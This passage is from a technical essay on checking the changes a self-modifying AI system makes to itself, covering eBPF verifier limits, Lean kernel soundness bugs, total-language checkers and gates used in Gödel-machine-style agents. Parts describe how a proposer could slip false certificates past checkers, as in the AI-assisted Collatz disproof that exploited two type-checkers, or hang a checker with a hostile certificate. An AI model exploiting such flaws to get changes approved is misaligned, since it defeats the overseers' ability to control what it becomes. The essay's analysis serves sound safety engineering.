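Upgrading a gate without certificates can also make it refuse programs it used to accept. Zingerman tested a new analysis that handles all the values of a loop counter together, so checking a loop of a thousand iterations can take two visits instead of a thousand. For 89 of the 382 programs that needed a lot of checking, the new analysis cut the checking by more than half. But of the 6,705 programs in the full test, 38 went from accepted to refused. These results were preliminary, and Zingerman was looking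 for ways to fix the problem. In a self-modifying system with a gate like this, an upgrade to the gate could rule out the system's present code. A certificate in a fixed logic avoids this problem because it remains a valid proof whatever heuristics the next checker uses.

Despite these refusals, the verifier still accepts some programs that run for an extremely long time. In *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that nests calls to a built-in loop function. The verifier accepted it, and they ran it for 800 seconds. They calculated that a program with deeper nesting could run for millions of years. In a conference talk, Sahu gave a smaller example, a loop of 1,000 iterations containing a loop of 100,000, which prints 100 million lines and takes about two minutes.

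The loop function is one of eBPF's helpers, which are ordinary kernel functions that eBPF programs may call and the verifier does not check. Jia, Sahu and colleagues counted 249 helpers in one version of Linux. Developers add about 50 more every two years, for tasks that eBPF cannot express or the verifier cannot approve. The researchers found 40 eBPF bugs in the kernel's records for 2021 and 2022, 18 of them in helpers. They also crashed the kernel by calling a faulty helper from a program that had passed the verifier. Refusing too many useful programs can therefore make a system less safe, if people respond by moving work into unchecked code. Engineers who run a strict gate for an AI system could be similarly tempted to give the agent tools that bypass it.

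### Can a general system be verified at all?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that the loss is much greater than some refused updates, because a system can be general or have a lasting certificate of safety, but not both.

In part of the paper, Gumbau Mezquita replies to a proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AI systems to finite machines that always halt, so that they can be checked exhaustively. He accepts that any single finite configuration could be checked this way, although it might take impossibly long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds in all finite configurations. This reply is correct, and it shows that a verifier for such systems cannot be complete. The function f above gives a similar result for total programs.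 A sound checker can still accept a general statement about every configuration if given a valid proof.

The paper's main argument concerns self-modification by a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves its safety. This follows from Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only once the system stops changing what it computes.

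That conclusion does not follow, as a small example shows. Call a program safe if it returns a result on every input, and let `next g` be the successor of g:

```
next g y = if g 0 == 0 then loop
           else g y + 1
```

This rule satisfies the theorem's conditions. The program that always returns 0 is safe, but its successor loops. A program that never returns anything has a successor that never returns anything either, and the successor of a program g depends only on what g computes. If the system starts with the program that always returns 1, its successors always return 2, then 3, then 4, and so on. The system never stops changing, but a short induction proves that every version is safe, even though no algorithm can judge every starting program.

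One could object that this system is far too simple to be general. But a general system can also have a lasting certificate for a particular property:

```
pay y = min 100 (plan y)
```

Here `plan` can be any program in a Turing-complete language that produces an amount to pay, and the agent may rewrite it repeatedly. If `plan` returns a number, `pay` returns at most 100, and if `plan` loops forever, the agent pays nothing. A proof about this one line covers every future version of `plan`, as long as all payments go through `pay` and the agent cannot change `pay`. The certificate does not show that the payments are wise. For a broad property such as "always acts in its users' interests", nobody knows how to write a wrapper like this, or even a precise statement to prove, so Gumbau Mezquita's pessimism is more reasonable there.

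The paper also considers verifiers that observe a program's behavior on finitely many inputs. For each such verifier, it constructs a series of programs that behave well on the observed inputs and badly on others, so the verifier approves every version though all are unsafe. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every verifier that finishes, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many behaviors. A proof checker doesn't need to inspect them, because one finite proof can cover every input.

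### What a refusal costs

In the forum exchange under the post *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a commenter who had done research on program verification accepted losing safe changes that have no proof. The commenter pointed out that the AI chooses which changes to propose. The impossibility theorems are about arbitrary programs, but an AI that needs approval can write code that is easy to reason about.

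The commenter suggested dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and drawing an arrow from group A to group B if any state in A could lead to any state in B. A program can then check every path through the diagram. Some of these paths may never occur in reality, so the method will refuse some safe changes, but it will not miss a real danger if the diagram is accurate.

A researcher working with MIRI agreed that undecidability was no reason to give up on verification, and disagreed only about the importance of Löb's theorem. Another commenter, who worked on program analysis, thought the researcher had made undecidability sound too harmless. Specialists run into it all the time and cope by building languages and methods in which it cannot arise.

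The point about choice is persuasive for changes that have no proof at all. Nobody who wanted a useful program would write `hunt`, and `hunt` would be easy to prove safe without its deletion command. No theorem guarantees that every useful change has a provable alternative, but a typical change, such as replacing a slow sorting function with a faster one, needs only a routine proof that both return the same list.

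Changes whose proof nobody has found are a bigger practical problem, as the eBPF refusals suggest. Better provers can reduce their number without loosening the gate's rules. Loosening the rules would also let more changes through, but a mistake there could admit a bad update that disables the gate, and no later check would catch it. A wrongly refused update can be resubmitted later with a better certificate.

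The delay is harder to accept when the old code is dangerous. If an agent finds a security hole in its own network code and needs a week to prove that its repair is correct, the hole stays open for that week. Engineers can prepare by giving the agent a simple fallback that they have already proved safe, such as shutting off the affected connection, or by letting a person approve urgent repairs.

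## Does guaranteed termination give anything that a time limit does not?

Guaranteed termination adds little to a checker that rejects a modification when time runs out, because such a checker always returns an answer in any language. A checker in a total language needs a time limit too, since a program that must halt can still run longer than anyone could wait. The guarantee matters more when certificates are programs, because a time limit does not stop the checker from accepting a circular proof. Even then, the logic only has to be consistent, and the proof assistant Lean has a consistency argument that does not rely on strong normalization.

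### Halting and halting soon

In the lambda calculus, a number can be a function that applies another function that many times. The number 2 is then

```
two f x = f (f x)
```

and `two succ 0` gives the ordinary number 2. The function `two` can also take itself as its argument:

```
two two f x  ->  two (two f) x
             ->  two f (two f x)
             ->  f (f (two f x))
             ->  f (f (f (f x)))
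```

The result applies f four times, so `two two` is the number 4. In general, applying the number m to the number n gives n^m. Each further `two` therefore raises 2 to the power of everything before it:

```
two two                2^2        4
two two two            2^4        16
two two two two        2^16       65,536
two two two two two    2^65,536   19,729 digits
```

The last program has 19 characters. System F gives it a type, and so does the simplest typed language if each copy of `two` gets its own type, so its evaluation must end whatever the order of the steps. But its normal form contains f 2^65,536 times, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10^80. With a sixth `two`, the number of times f appears would have so many digits that the digit count itself would be 19,728 digits long. The eBPF programs that pass the Linux verifier and could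 run for millions of years have the same problem on a smaller scale.

An AI system could send such a program to its gate. If certificates may rely on conversion, one line can state an equation with five twos on one side, and the type-checker may have to evaluate that side. Mario Carneiro, who built a second type-checker for Lean, writes in *Lean4Lean* that the computation needed to test conversion is "galactically large" in the worst case. He aims only to check ordinary Lean projects, not hostile input, but the input to a gate for self-modifications may not be ordinary.

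Type-checkers use shortcuts to avoid most of this work. Lean's first looks for an easy match, such as the same function with matching arguments on both sides, and evaluates further only if it finds none. It also has built-in arithmetic for ordinary numbers. In binary, 2^65,536 takes about eight kilobytes, so a computer can calculate it almost immediately. The proposer's choice of notation can therefore determine whether an equation is quick or infeasible to check.

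The gate needs a limit in any case:

```
gate limit c =
    if check c answers within limit
    then that answer
    else refuse
```

A time limit cannot make a sound checker unsound, because it only adds refusals. Unlike the step limit in the bounded score that let an agent decline, it applies to the checker and leaves the property being proved unchanged. With a time limit, engineers could write the checker in C or Python and still get an answer to every proposal.

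### What a total language adds

A total language makes it easier to prove things about the checker, because `check c` has a value for every c. A proof can treat `check` as an ordinary mathematical function and consider two cases, accept and refuse. A language that allows endless loops adds a third case, in which `check c` has no value. Engineers can still prove soundness, meaning that every change the checker accepts has the required property, but they have to keep track of the third case throughout the proof or use a logic designed for programs that may loop.

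Totality also makes the verdict on each certificate independent of the machine. With a ten-second limit, a gate might accept a certificate on a fast computer and reject it on a busy one, and an auditor might later be unable to reproduce the decision. Limiting steps instead of seconds solves this in any language, but a new version of the checker might need more steps than the old one and reject a certificate that used to pass.

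A checker written in a total language would eventually reach a verdict on every certificate, so a time-out means only that it needed longer. In a Turing-complete language, a time-out might also mean that the checker would never have answered. Knowing that the checker would finish helps engineers who can raise the limit, but it has no practical use in the case of the five twos, where no feasible limit would be long enough.

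A time limit does not protect against a certificate like `bad`, which calls itself instead of proving its statement. The type-checker accepts `bad` without running it, so the limit never applies. Having the gate run certificates would help for some statements. If the statement is that some number has a property, the gate can run the certificate, get the number and test it. But a certificate for a statement about every list is a function from lists to proofs, and running it successfully on a thousand lists leaves the others unchecked.

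Guaranteed termination does rule out `bad`, but the protection comes from consistency, and normalization is only one way to establish that.

### A looping proof in Lean

Lean's logic is a dependent type theory close to Coq's, and most of its users assumed that evaluation in it always ends. Abel and Coquand (2019), in *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality*, showed that it does not have to. They refuted a conjecture of Benjamin Werner, who had worked on *Coq in Coq*. The failure depends on two features that Lean has:

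- A statement can begin "for every statement P", where P may be that statement itself. Logicians call this impredicativity.
- Any two proofs of the same statement count as equal, so the type-checker never has to look inside them. This is proof irrelevance.

Let T be the statement "for every statement P, P implies P", and let S be "T implies T". Both are obviously true, and the function `id`, which returns its argument, proves S. Carneiro's version of the loop for Lean is, in simplified form:

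```
delta z   = z S id z
omega A a = cast S A delta
knot      = omega S id omega
```

Here z is a proof of T, and `delta` is a roundabout proof of S. The function `omega` takes any statement A with a proof a, and returns a proof of A. It does this by converting `delta` into a proof of A, although it could return a unchanged. The conversion uses `cast S A`, which turns a proof of S into a proof of A if the two statements are equal. Lean treats equivalent statements as equal, and S and A are equivalent because both have proofs.

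If S and A are the same statement, `cast` has nothing to do, and evaluation removes it. By proof irrelevance, this depends only on the two statements and not on how someone proved them equal. So `knot` evaluates as follows:

```
omega S id omega  ->  cast S S delta omega
                  ->  delta omega
                  ->  omega S id omega
```

The last line is the same as the first, so evaluation never ends. Abel and Coquand adapted the example from Girard's for System F extended with a test for whether two types are equal. Functions in System F have to treat all types alike, and `cast` breaks this rule by behaving differently when S and A match.

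In the discussion thread *Normalization fails in lean*, Carneiro (2019) described the result as a surprise. The last open question in his master's thesis had been whether Lean normalizes, and he had expected that it does. Another participant, Patrick Massot, asked, "Should we care?"

Guaranteed termination adds little to soundness beyond what a time limit provides. The loop `knot` proves T, which is true and has an ordinary proof that halts, whereas `bad` could prove any statement. Abel and Coquand note that their example does not threaten consistency. But such a loop can affect type-checking outside proofs. Carneiro gives a true equation whose left side is a term that depends on a looping proof and whose right side is the number 1. A type-checker that tries to confirm the equation by evaluating the left side runs forever unless it has a time limit. With a limit, it rejects the true equation,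 which is a safe mistake.

### Type-checking that no algorithm can decide

Carneiro's thesis had already proved that no algorithm can decide type-checking for Lean's theory. Lean allows a function to call itself if a proof shows that the calls end, and a theorem can assume such a proof as a hypothesis even if none exists. Under the false hypothesis that counting upward always ends, a legal function can run some program m for one step, then two steps, and so on, and return 0 once m has halted.

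Proof irrelevance lets evaluation continue the search without examining the hypothesis. The search therefore converts to 0 exactly when m halts, so an algorithm that decided every conversion would solve the halting problem.

Lean's type-checker therefore cannot both halt on every input and accept every valid proof. In a 2019 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Floris van Doorn, who works on Lean's mathematical library, said that he had never run into a valid proof that Lean failed to accept for this reason. He added that a user can always supply more detail to help the type-checker. A proposer whose certificate fails could do the same. The verified type-checker for Coq does accept every term that its rules allow, so Lean loses completeness by lacking normalization, but it does not lose soundness.

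### A model in set theory

Carneiro's thesis interprets Lean's logic in set theory to show that the logic is consistent. The interpretation assigns a set to each type and an element of that set to each program of the type. A true statement becomes a set with one element, and a false statement becomes the empty set. If every typing rule respects this assignment, no program can prove a false statement, because the empty set has no element to assign to that program.

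This argument does not involve evaluating programs, so loops do not affect it. Every proof of T, including the loop `knot`, stands for the only element of the set for T. A rule that allowed `bad` would fail, because it would have to produce an element of the empty set. Lean's kernel, like Coq's, excludes `bad` by restricting recursion. Lean's theory therefore still needs such restrictions, but they do not have to make every sequence of evaluation steps end.

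The model assumes ordinary set theory plus infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, the very large sizes that Fallenstein and Kumar also needed. A consistent logic can still prove false statements, so users want to know more than that Lean is consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved that Lean and this extended set theory have exactly the same theorems in the language of second-order arithmetic, which can express statements about what a program does on every input. A mathematician who accepts the set theory can therefore accept Lean's theorems about software as true.

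These results concern the theory on paper. Carneiro points out that his original consistency proof no longer applies directly to Lean 4, because Lean 4 changed the theory by adding more complicated nested data types and a rule that treats a record as equal to one rebuilt from its fields. Later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of these changes.

### A Lean type-checker with fuel

Lean4Lean is a type-checker for Lean 4 written in Lean itself. It checked Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and its dependencies in 58.8 minutes. The official C++ kernel took 44.5 minutes. Lean4Lean can also check its own source code.

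Carneiro could not prove that the type-checker always halts, since Lean's theory does not normalize. Even without `knot`, he would have expected Gödel's theorem to make the proof difficult, because such a proof tends to require a logic about as strong as the one being checked. Sozeau and colleagues avoided this problem for Coq by assuming strong normalization as an axiom. The same axiom would be false for Lean, and adding it would let users prove anything.

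He instead gave the type-checker a limited supply of fuel. Its four central functions call one another, and each nested call uses one unit. When the fuel runs out, the type-checker stops with an error. A limit of 1,000 is enough for all of Mathlib. This time limit guarantees termination and so makes the type-checker a total function, which Lean's logic can reason about without any assumption about normalization.

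Carneiro has proved that the four functions are correct when the list of existing definitions is fixed, apart from some unfinished parts. For example, if the conversion test returns yes, the two terms are convertible. The unfinished parts include data types and the command that adds a new definition, which anyone using the kernel needs.

The proof also relies on unique typing, the property that any two types of the same term are convertible. Carneiro's thesis included a proof of this property, but he later found an error in one of the lemmas. He still believes the property holds, but it is now a conjecture. Lean's consistency does not depend on it.

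The attempt to prove the type-checker correct also exposed a soundness bug in the official kernel. Lean stores a short summary of every expression, including 20 bits that record which of the expression's variables still lack a value. An expression nested about 17 million levels deep could overflow this field. The code detected the overflow and printed an error message, but then continued with the default value 0, which stands for no such variables. The kernel could then treat an expression that depended on a variable as a constant, and Carneiro could derive a contradiction from this.

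Turner keeps functions total with default values, as in his `head`. Lean's default also ensured that the function always returned something, but the value it returned was the worst possible answer. Lean's developers changed the code to crash on overflow. The repair is incomplete because Lean's logic still uses the old definition. Carneiro's proof therefore relies on an assumption about this function that is strictly false, although no run can reach a case where the assumption fails.

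### Kernel bugs in 2026

Lean 3's kernel had no reported soundness bugs. Lean 4 added features to the kernel, mostly for speed, and some of them introduced bugs. In July 2026 its developers released two urgent fixes within a week.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel get any statement accepted, but such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. Lean's developers recommend checking untrusted proofs with a tool called comparator, which the bug did not affect.

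Another bug did get past comparator. On July 25, Ramana Kumar, who had worked with Fallenstein on reflection in HOL, published an AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers posted a fix within an hour. skybrian quotes the developers' explanation in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A data type can have a parameter that its contents never use. When the kernel simplified certain nested types, it dropped these parameters before checking them, so a proof could include an ill-typed term there undetected. Lean's usual front end would have caught the term, but a program can send definitions directly to the kernel.

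The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent type-checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the parameters that the official kernel dropped, but the hidden term exploited an unrelated bug in how nanoda checked access to a record's fields. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and Bailey had fixed it shortly before Kumar published the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

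A proof checker can also accept a false proof when its kernel has no fault. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct because of a bug in a low-level function that extracts substrings.

None of these bugs came from a program that fails to normalize. Coq's users assume that its theory is strongly normalizing, yet its kernel had about one critical bug a year. Choosing a normalizing logic would have done little to prevent these failures. In the Collatz case, a person working with an AI model produced a certificate that exploited two different checkers, and a proposer that searches for any acceptable certificate could do the same.

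### Independent type-checkers

If a gate requires approval from two independently written checkers, a false certificate passes only if it exploits a bug in each. Lean users increasingly rely on this method. Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs many Lean type-checkers on the same tests. Its maintainers especially want more tests with invalid proofs, since a checker that accepted everything would pass every test with a valid proof.

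In February 2026 Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, reported in the Zulip Chat Archive that Lean Kernel Arena had five separate checkers. A later round, shown on the site's *Test "init"* page, includes more than a dozen, though several could not process that test. A second check can take less time than the first. On one of Lean's basic libraries, the official kernel took 66.9 seconds, nanoda 37.3 and Lean4Lean 94.5. Bailey attributes nanoda's speed partly to its having only one job, which allows simpler data structures.

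The method works only if the checkers do not share mistakes. Lean4Lean follows the C++ code closely and had the same bug with dropped parameters. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean is not really an independent implementation. Its value comes more from the proofs about it than from a second design. After the Collatz case, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advised anyone who must deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

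### Total fragments and polynomial time

Engineers do not have to choose between a language in which every program halts and one that guarantees nothing. Lean, Idris and F* are general languages with a total fragment, a part in which the compiler requires every function to halt. An AI system's gate could have its checker in the fragment and its search for certificates outside it:

```
total    check  : Change -> Verdict
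partial  search : Statement -> Certificate
```

The language has to keep the two parts separate, because a proof that could call a looping function would allow `bad` again. In Lean, a programmer can mark a function as `partial` to skip the termination proof, but only if its result type is known to have at least one value. Lean then hides the function's definition from proofs. The program `search` can run forever or return nonsense without affecting the logic, because `check` examines whatever it returns.

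Other languages restrict programs further, so that each one finishes within a number of steps given by a polynomial in the size of its input, such as n² or n³. Counting-down recursion alone does not ensure this:

```
twice []      = []
twice (x : r) = x : x : twice r

grow []       = [0]
grow (x : r)  = twice (grow r)
```

Both functions obey Turner's rule. `twice` doubles the length of a list, and `grow` doubles once for each item in its input. Given a list of 300 items, `grow` would build a list of 2^300 items, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

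In 1992 Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook published a rule that prevents this. A function may recurse over its original input but not over a result that another recursion is still building. The rule allows `twice` on its own but forbids `grow`, which makes `twice` recurse over the result of `grow r`. Bellantoni and Cook proved that the programs their rule allows compute exactly the functions computable in polynomial time.

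Like Turner's rule, theirs excludes some good programs. Insertion sort needs at most about n² steps, but the rule forbids it because it inserts each item into the already sorted remainder of the list, and so recurses over a result of recursion. The proof checker that reads a list of formulas has a similar problem because it searches `old`, a list it builds as it goes, but a programmer could have it search the earlier lines of the original certificate instead. A complete conversion test for dependent types is impossible in such a language, because the five twos alone need far more than polynomial time.

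A polynomial bound can also be too large. A program that takes n^10 steps on a certificate of n lines would take 10^30 steps on a certificate of a thousand lines. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 30 trillion years to finish. Engineers still have to look at the actual formula or set a time limit.

| Host language | Certain answer | Bounded time | Proving the checker correct | What engineers cannot write |
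|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully total, such as System T | Yes, eventually | Only with a limit | Easiest, since every expression has a value | A complete interpreter for the language's own programs; some algorithms need recoding |
| General with a total fragment, such as Lean | Yes, inside the fragment | Only with a limit | As easy inside the fragment; much harder outside it | Nothing overall; the fragment has the limits of a total language |
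| General with a time limit, such as C | Yes, counting a time-out as a refusal | Yes | Harder, since the proof must describe loops and memory | Nothing, but the limit cuts off long runs |
| Polynomial-time | Yes | Yes, though the bound may be too large to be useful | Easy in principle, but few tools exist | A complete conversion test; some fast algorithms, such as insertion sort |

A total fragment with a step limit has most of the advantages of both approaches for a gate that reads certificates line by line. The engineers can prove the checker correct as an ordinary function. They can also calculate the limit from the certificate's size, for example as n³ × s steps for n lines of at most s symbols, so that the checker never times out on a certificate short enough for the gate to read. If certificates may rely on conversion, no practical limit covers every valid one, so the gate rejects some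 of them and the proposer has to write out more of the calculation and resubmit the change.

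## How much of an AI system's self-modification could such a checker cover?

A checker could cover many changes to ordinary code today, as long as someone can state exactly what the new code must do. It could cover much less of a change to a prompt or to a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The host language makes little difference here, because for most changes meant to make an AI system behave better, nobody has a precise statement of "better" for a certificate to prove.

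### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes the Gödel machine as a computer that runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the environment and can start out as any ordinary learning method. The other generates possible rewrites and searches for a proof of this theorem about one of them:

```
expected utility of switching
to the rewrite now
    >  expected utility of keeping the
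       present code and searching on
```

When it finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The searcher can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as one that adds an axiom and one that applies a rule to two earlier lines. None of these instructions can add an invalid line, so the machine only has to compare the last line with the required form. Engineers could write the instructions and this comparison in System T. The programs that build the proofs are in a Turing-complete language, but the searcher stops each one after a set number of steps.

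The search gives short programs more time than long ones. If the language has 10 instructions, a given 30-instruction program gets about 1/10^30 of the total time. If that program would find the proof in a thousand steps, the whole search may take about 10^33 steps. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because the factor of 10^30 does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine may replace the searcher with a faster one, but the original searcher has to find the first replacement.

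Schmidhuber also proves that every rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal relative to the axioms and to what its searcher would go on to find. The right side of the inequality includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later, so the proof also covers the option of waiting for something better. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true for a rewrite to be a real improvement.

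The axioms must describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards, the resources each action uses and the environment. If the machine is uncertain about the environment, the axioms must specify a set of probability distributions that contains the true one. If the set is wide, such as all computable distributions, there may be few rewrites that are provably better under every distribution in it. A narrower set makes proofs easier but may leave out the true distribution.

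Some rewrites avoid most of this difficulty. For example, doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the brief time it takes in almost any environment. The machine only needs to prove which of the two expected utilities is larger, not calculate them. Like any checker that relies on proofs, it will miss improvements that have no proof.

### What present systems change

Most self-modifying systems of 2025 and 2026 change the code and text around a language model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys several. Gödel Agent patches its own program while it runs. Live-SWE-Agent writes new tools for itself while working on a software problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which version of an agent to develop further based on how well its descendants perform. Moser and colleagues note that an update can also be a new checkpoint, which is a saved set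 of weights.

The gates in these systems mostly rely on tests and scores. Three systems show how much a gate can guarantee when measurements replace some or all of the Gödel machine's proofs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues dropped proofs because they consider most changes impossible in practice to prove beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might look useful, but whether it helps the agent or only confuses it depends on the language model's training.

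The system starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The model's weights never change. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

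To save money, the tests come in stages. On SWE-bench, a set of tasks in existing Python projects, each new agent attempts 10 tasks, and 50 more if it passes the first stage. An agent that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two attempts another 140.

The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% for the first agent to 50% for the best one. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace a piece of text in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The gains carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the search. With that model, the first agent solved 19% of the tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

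The archive also accepts agents that score lower than their parents. The best agent's lineage includes two such drops, so a gate that required every change to raise the score would have blocked that lineage.

Zhang and colleagues prove nothing about their agents, and the benchmark scores are uncertain. If the 60 tasks were a random sample, a score of 40% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a small gain over a parent could easily be luck, though a rise from 20% to 50% could not. The benchmarks also measure only coding ability. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could make an agent's faults worse over successive generations. They ran the agents in a sandbox with time limits, recorded every change and found no evidence of harmful behavior.

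### Statistical Gödel Machines

When scores are noisy, keeping the highest scorer of many candidates favors lucky ones. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by requiring a statistical certificate, which is evidence from new data that a candidate scores higher than the current version.

Their method sets a total allowance for error, such as 5%, and divides it among all the attempts the system will ever make. Attempt k gets 0.05/(k(k+1)):

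```
attempt      1      2       3       4
allowance    0.025  0.0083  0.0042  0.0025
total        0.025  0.0333  0.0375  0.04
```

After k attempts the allowances add up to 0.05 × k/(k+1), which is always below 5%. The system freezes each candidate before drawing new data, and accepts it only if it passes a test that a version that was no better would pass with a probability of at most that attempt's allowance. The chance of ever accepting a change that is no improvement is at most the sum of the allowances, so it stays below 5% even though each accepted change influences later proposals.

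Wu and colleagues prove this theorem assuming that each test is valid. A valid test needs properly sampled data and an evaluator that the system cannot modify. The theorem covers only the average score on the chosen data, so an accepted change could still cause a rare disaster.

The demonstration used an image classifier, so here the weights do change. The classifier trained for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. Three copies then trained for 20 more at different learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights. The copy that did best on development data was tested against the original on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. The new version was right and the original wrong on 3,941 draws, and the reverse was true on 954. If the two were equally good, the probability of a split at least this favorable to the new version would be about 2 × 10^-427, so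 the system installed the new version.

The second round started from the new version and produced a candidate that looked 0.4 percentage points better on the development data. In the confirmation test it won 401 draws and lost 405, so the system kept the old weights.

In a separate simulation, Wu and colleagues tested the error rate on 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes to a numerical program. A gate that relied on eight quick comparisons accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the sequences. Their method accepted none and produced a slightly better final program, but the method needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that allowed a 5% error on every attempt also made no mistakes in this simulation and needed fewer comparisons than their method.

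Small improvements are expensive to confirm. For one general test, Wu and colleagues give a number of comparisons that is always enough:

```
n > (2 / g^2) * (sqrt(ln(1/a))
                 + sqrt(ln(1/b)))^2
```

Here g is the true gain, a is the allowance and b is the acceptable chance of missing the gain. To detect a gain of one percentage point with 90% probability, the system needs about 236,000 comparisons on the first attempt and 368,000 on the tenth, according to the formula. Wu and colleagues also prove that the system will accept only finitely many changes if the strength of each attempt's new evidence has a fixed limit. To keep improving, a system must gather stronger evidence over time or find a valid way to share evidence between attempts.

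They also apply their standard to their own earlier results. They no longer count their reported gains on CIFAR-10 (an image benchmark) and LunarLander (a simulated landing task) as certified, because the published bounds did not support the decisions to accept.

### A self-modifying Lean agent

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent built to prove theorems. The agent may rewrite its prompts, its tools and its whole method of working. A fixed program that the agent cannot change decides whether to accept each proof.

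The fixed program combines the original statement with the agent's proof and runs Lean on the result, ignoring the agent's report of success. It rejects proofs that contain `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing step, and proofs with commands that could substitute a different theorem. The agent's code runs in a separate process on copied files, and the fixed program reverts or rejects any change to protected files.

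The agent trains on 76 problems. When every current agent can solve a problem, the fixed program replaces it with a new one, and the new problems are harder once the best agent has mastered a level. After 15 generations, the best agent proved 45.1% of 244 test problems that it had not trained on, compared with 12.7% for the first agent. In a run that kept the same 76 problems throughout, the better of the two agents tested reached 32.0%. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so the gap between 45.1% and 32.0% could be partly due to chance. A hand-designed system with a different language model had already reached 99.2%.

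The agent mostly improved by using Lean's error messages to repair a complete proof, and by checking that lemmas existed before using them. Some versions tried to split a theorem into lemmas and prove them separately, but the lemmas often did not combine into a complete proof. One such version needed to start other programs, which the fixed program does not allow, and its simplified descendant performed badly.

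Lean therefore certifies each theorem, but no proof covers the agent's new code. The system measures whether the new code makes the agent better, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. A coding agent can pass a test with a wrong program because the test tries only some inputs, but an agent that proves theorems can earn credit for a false one only by exploiting a fault in Lean or in the fixed program. Such faults exist, since the fixed program used Lean 4.30.0, which predates the kernel repairs of July 2026.

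### Proofs about code

Much of what these systems change is ordinary code, and proving properties of such code takes far less work than it used to. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Proofs on this scale once took years of expert work, and the proof for the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years.

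The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding software large numbers of unusual inputs. Each library has small test programs that pass arbitrary data to its functions. Claude proved that 239 of these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input up to the size limit. Some libraries had bugs that made this false at first, and Claude had to fix them before it could complete the proof.

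EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. The test programs are single-threaded, so the theorems do not cover faults that arise when several parts of a program run at once. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof about the complete run of an ordinary Linux program on x86.

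The property is also weak, since a compression library that silently damaged every file would satisfy it. Engineers could rule that out by also requiring that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, which takes one line to state. A gate for a self-modifying agent could require certificates for both properties whenever the agent changes a library it depends on.

A short statement can need a very long proof. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the figure in its title for the library project, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a 13-million-line Lean proof that Claude wrote in 11 days for a theorem that fits on one line. Although nobody has to read such a proof, someone has to read the statement and judge whether it is the right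 one.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs suits language models because the checker rejects anything they make up. However, the checker cannot catch a made-up specification. An Anthropic engineer recently had Opus 5.5 describe the Claude Agent SDK, the company's toolkit for building agents, in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the bugs were real but note that such a run does not establish that the code is correct. They think the hard part is now choosing what to prove and how to model the software.

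### Proofs about weights

A network's weights don't divide into parts with separate jobs that an engineer could specify one by one. Researchers instead prove properties of the network's outputs over a range of inputs. The property they most often prove is local robustness, which means that every image close enough to a given image gets the same label.

A tiny network with one input shows how such a proof works:

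```
a = max 0 x
b = max 0 (1 - x)
y = a + b
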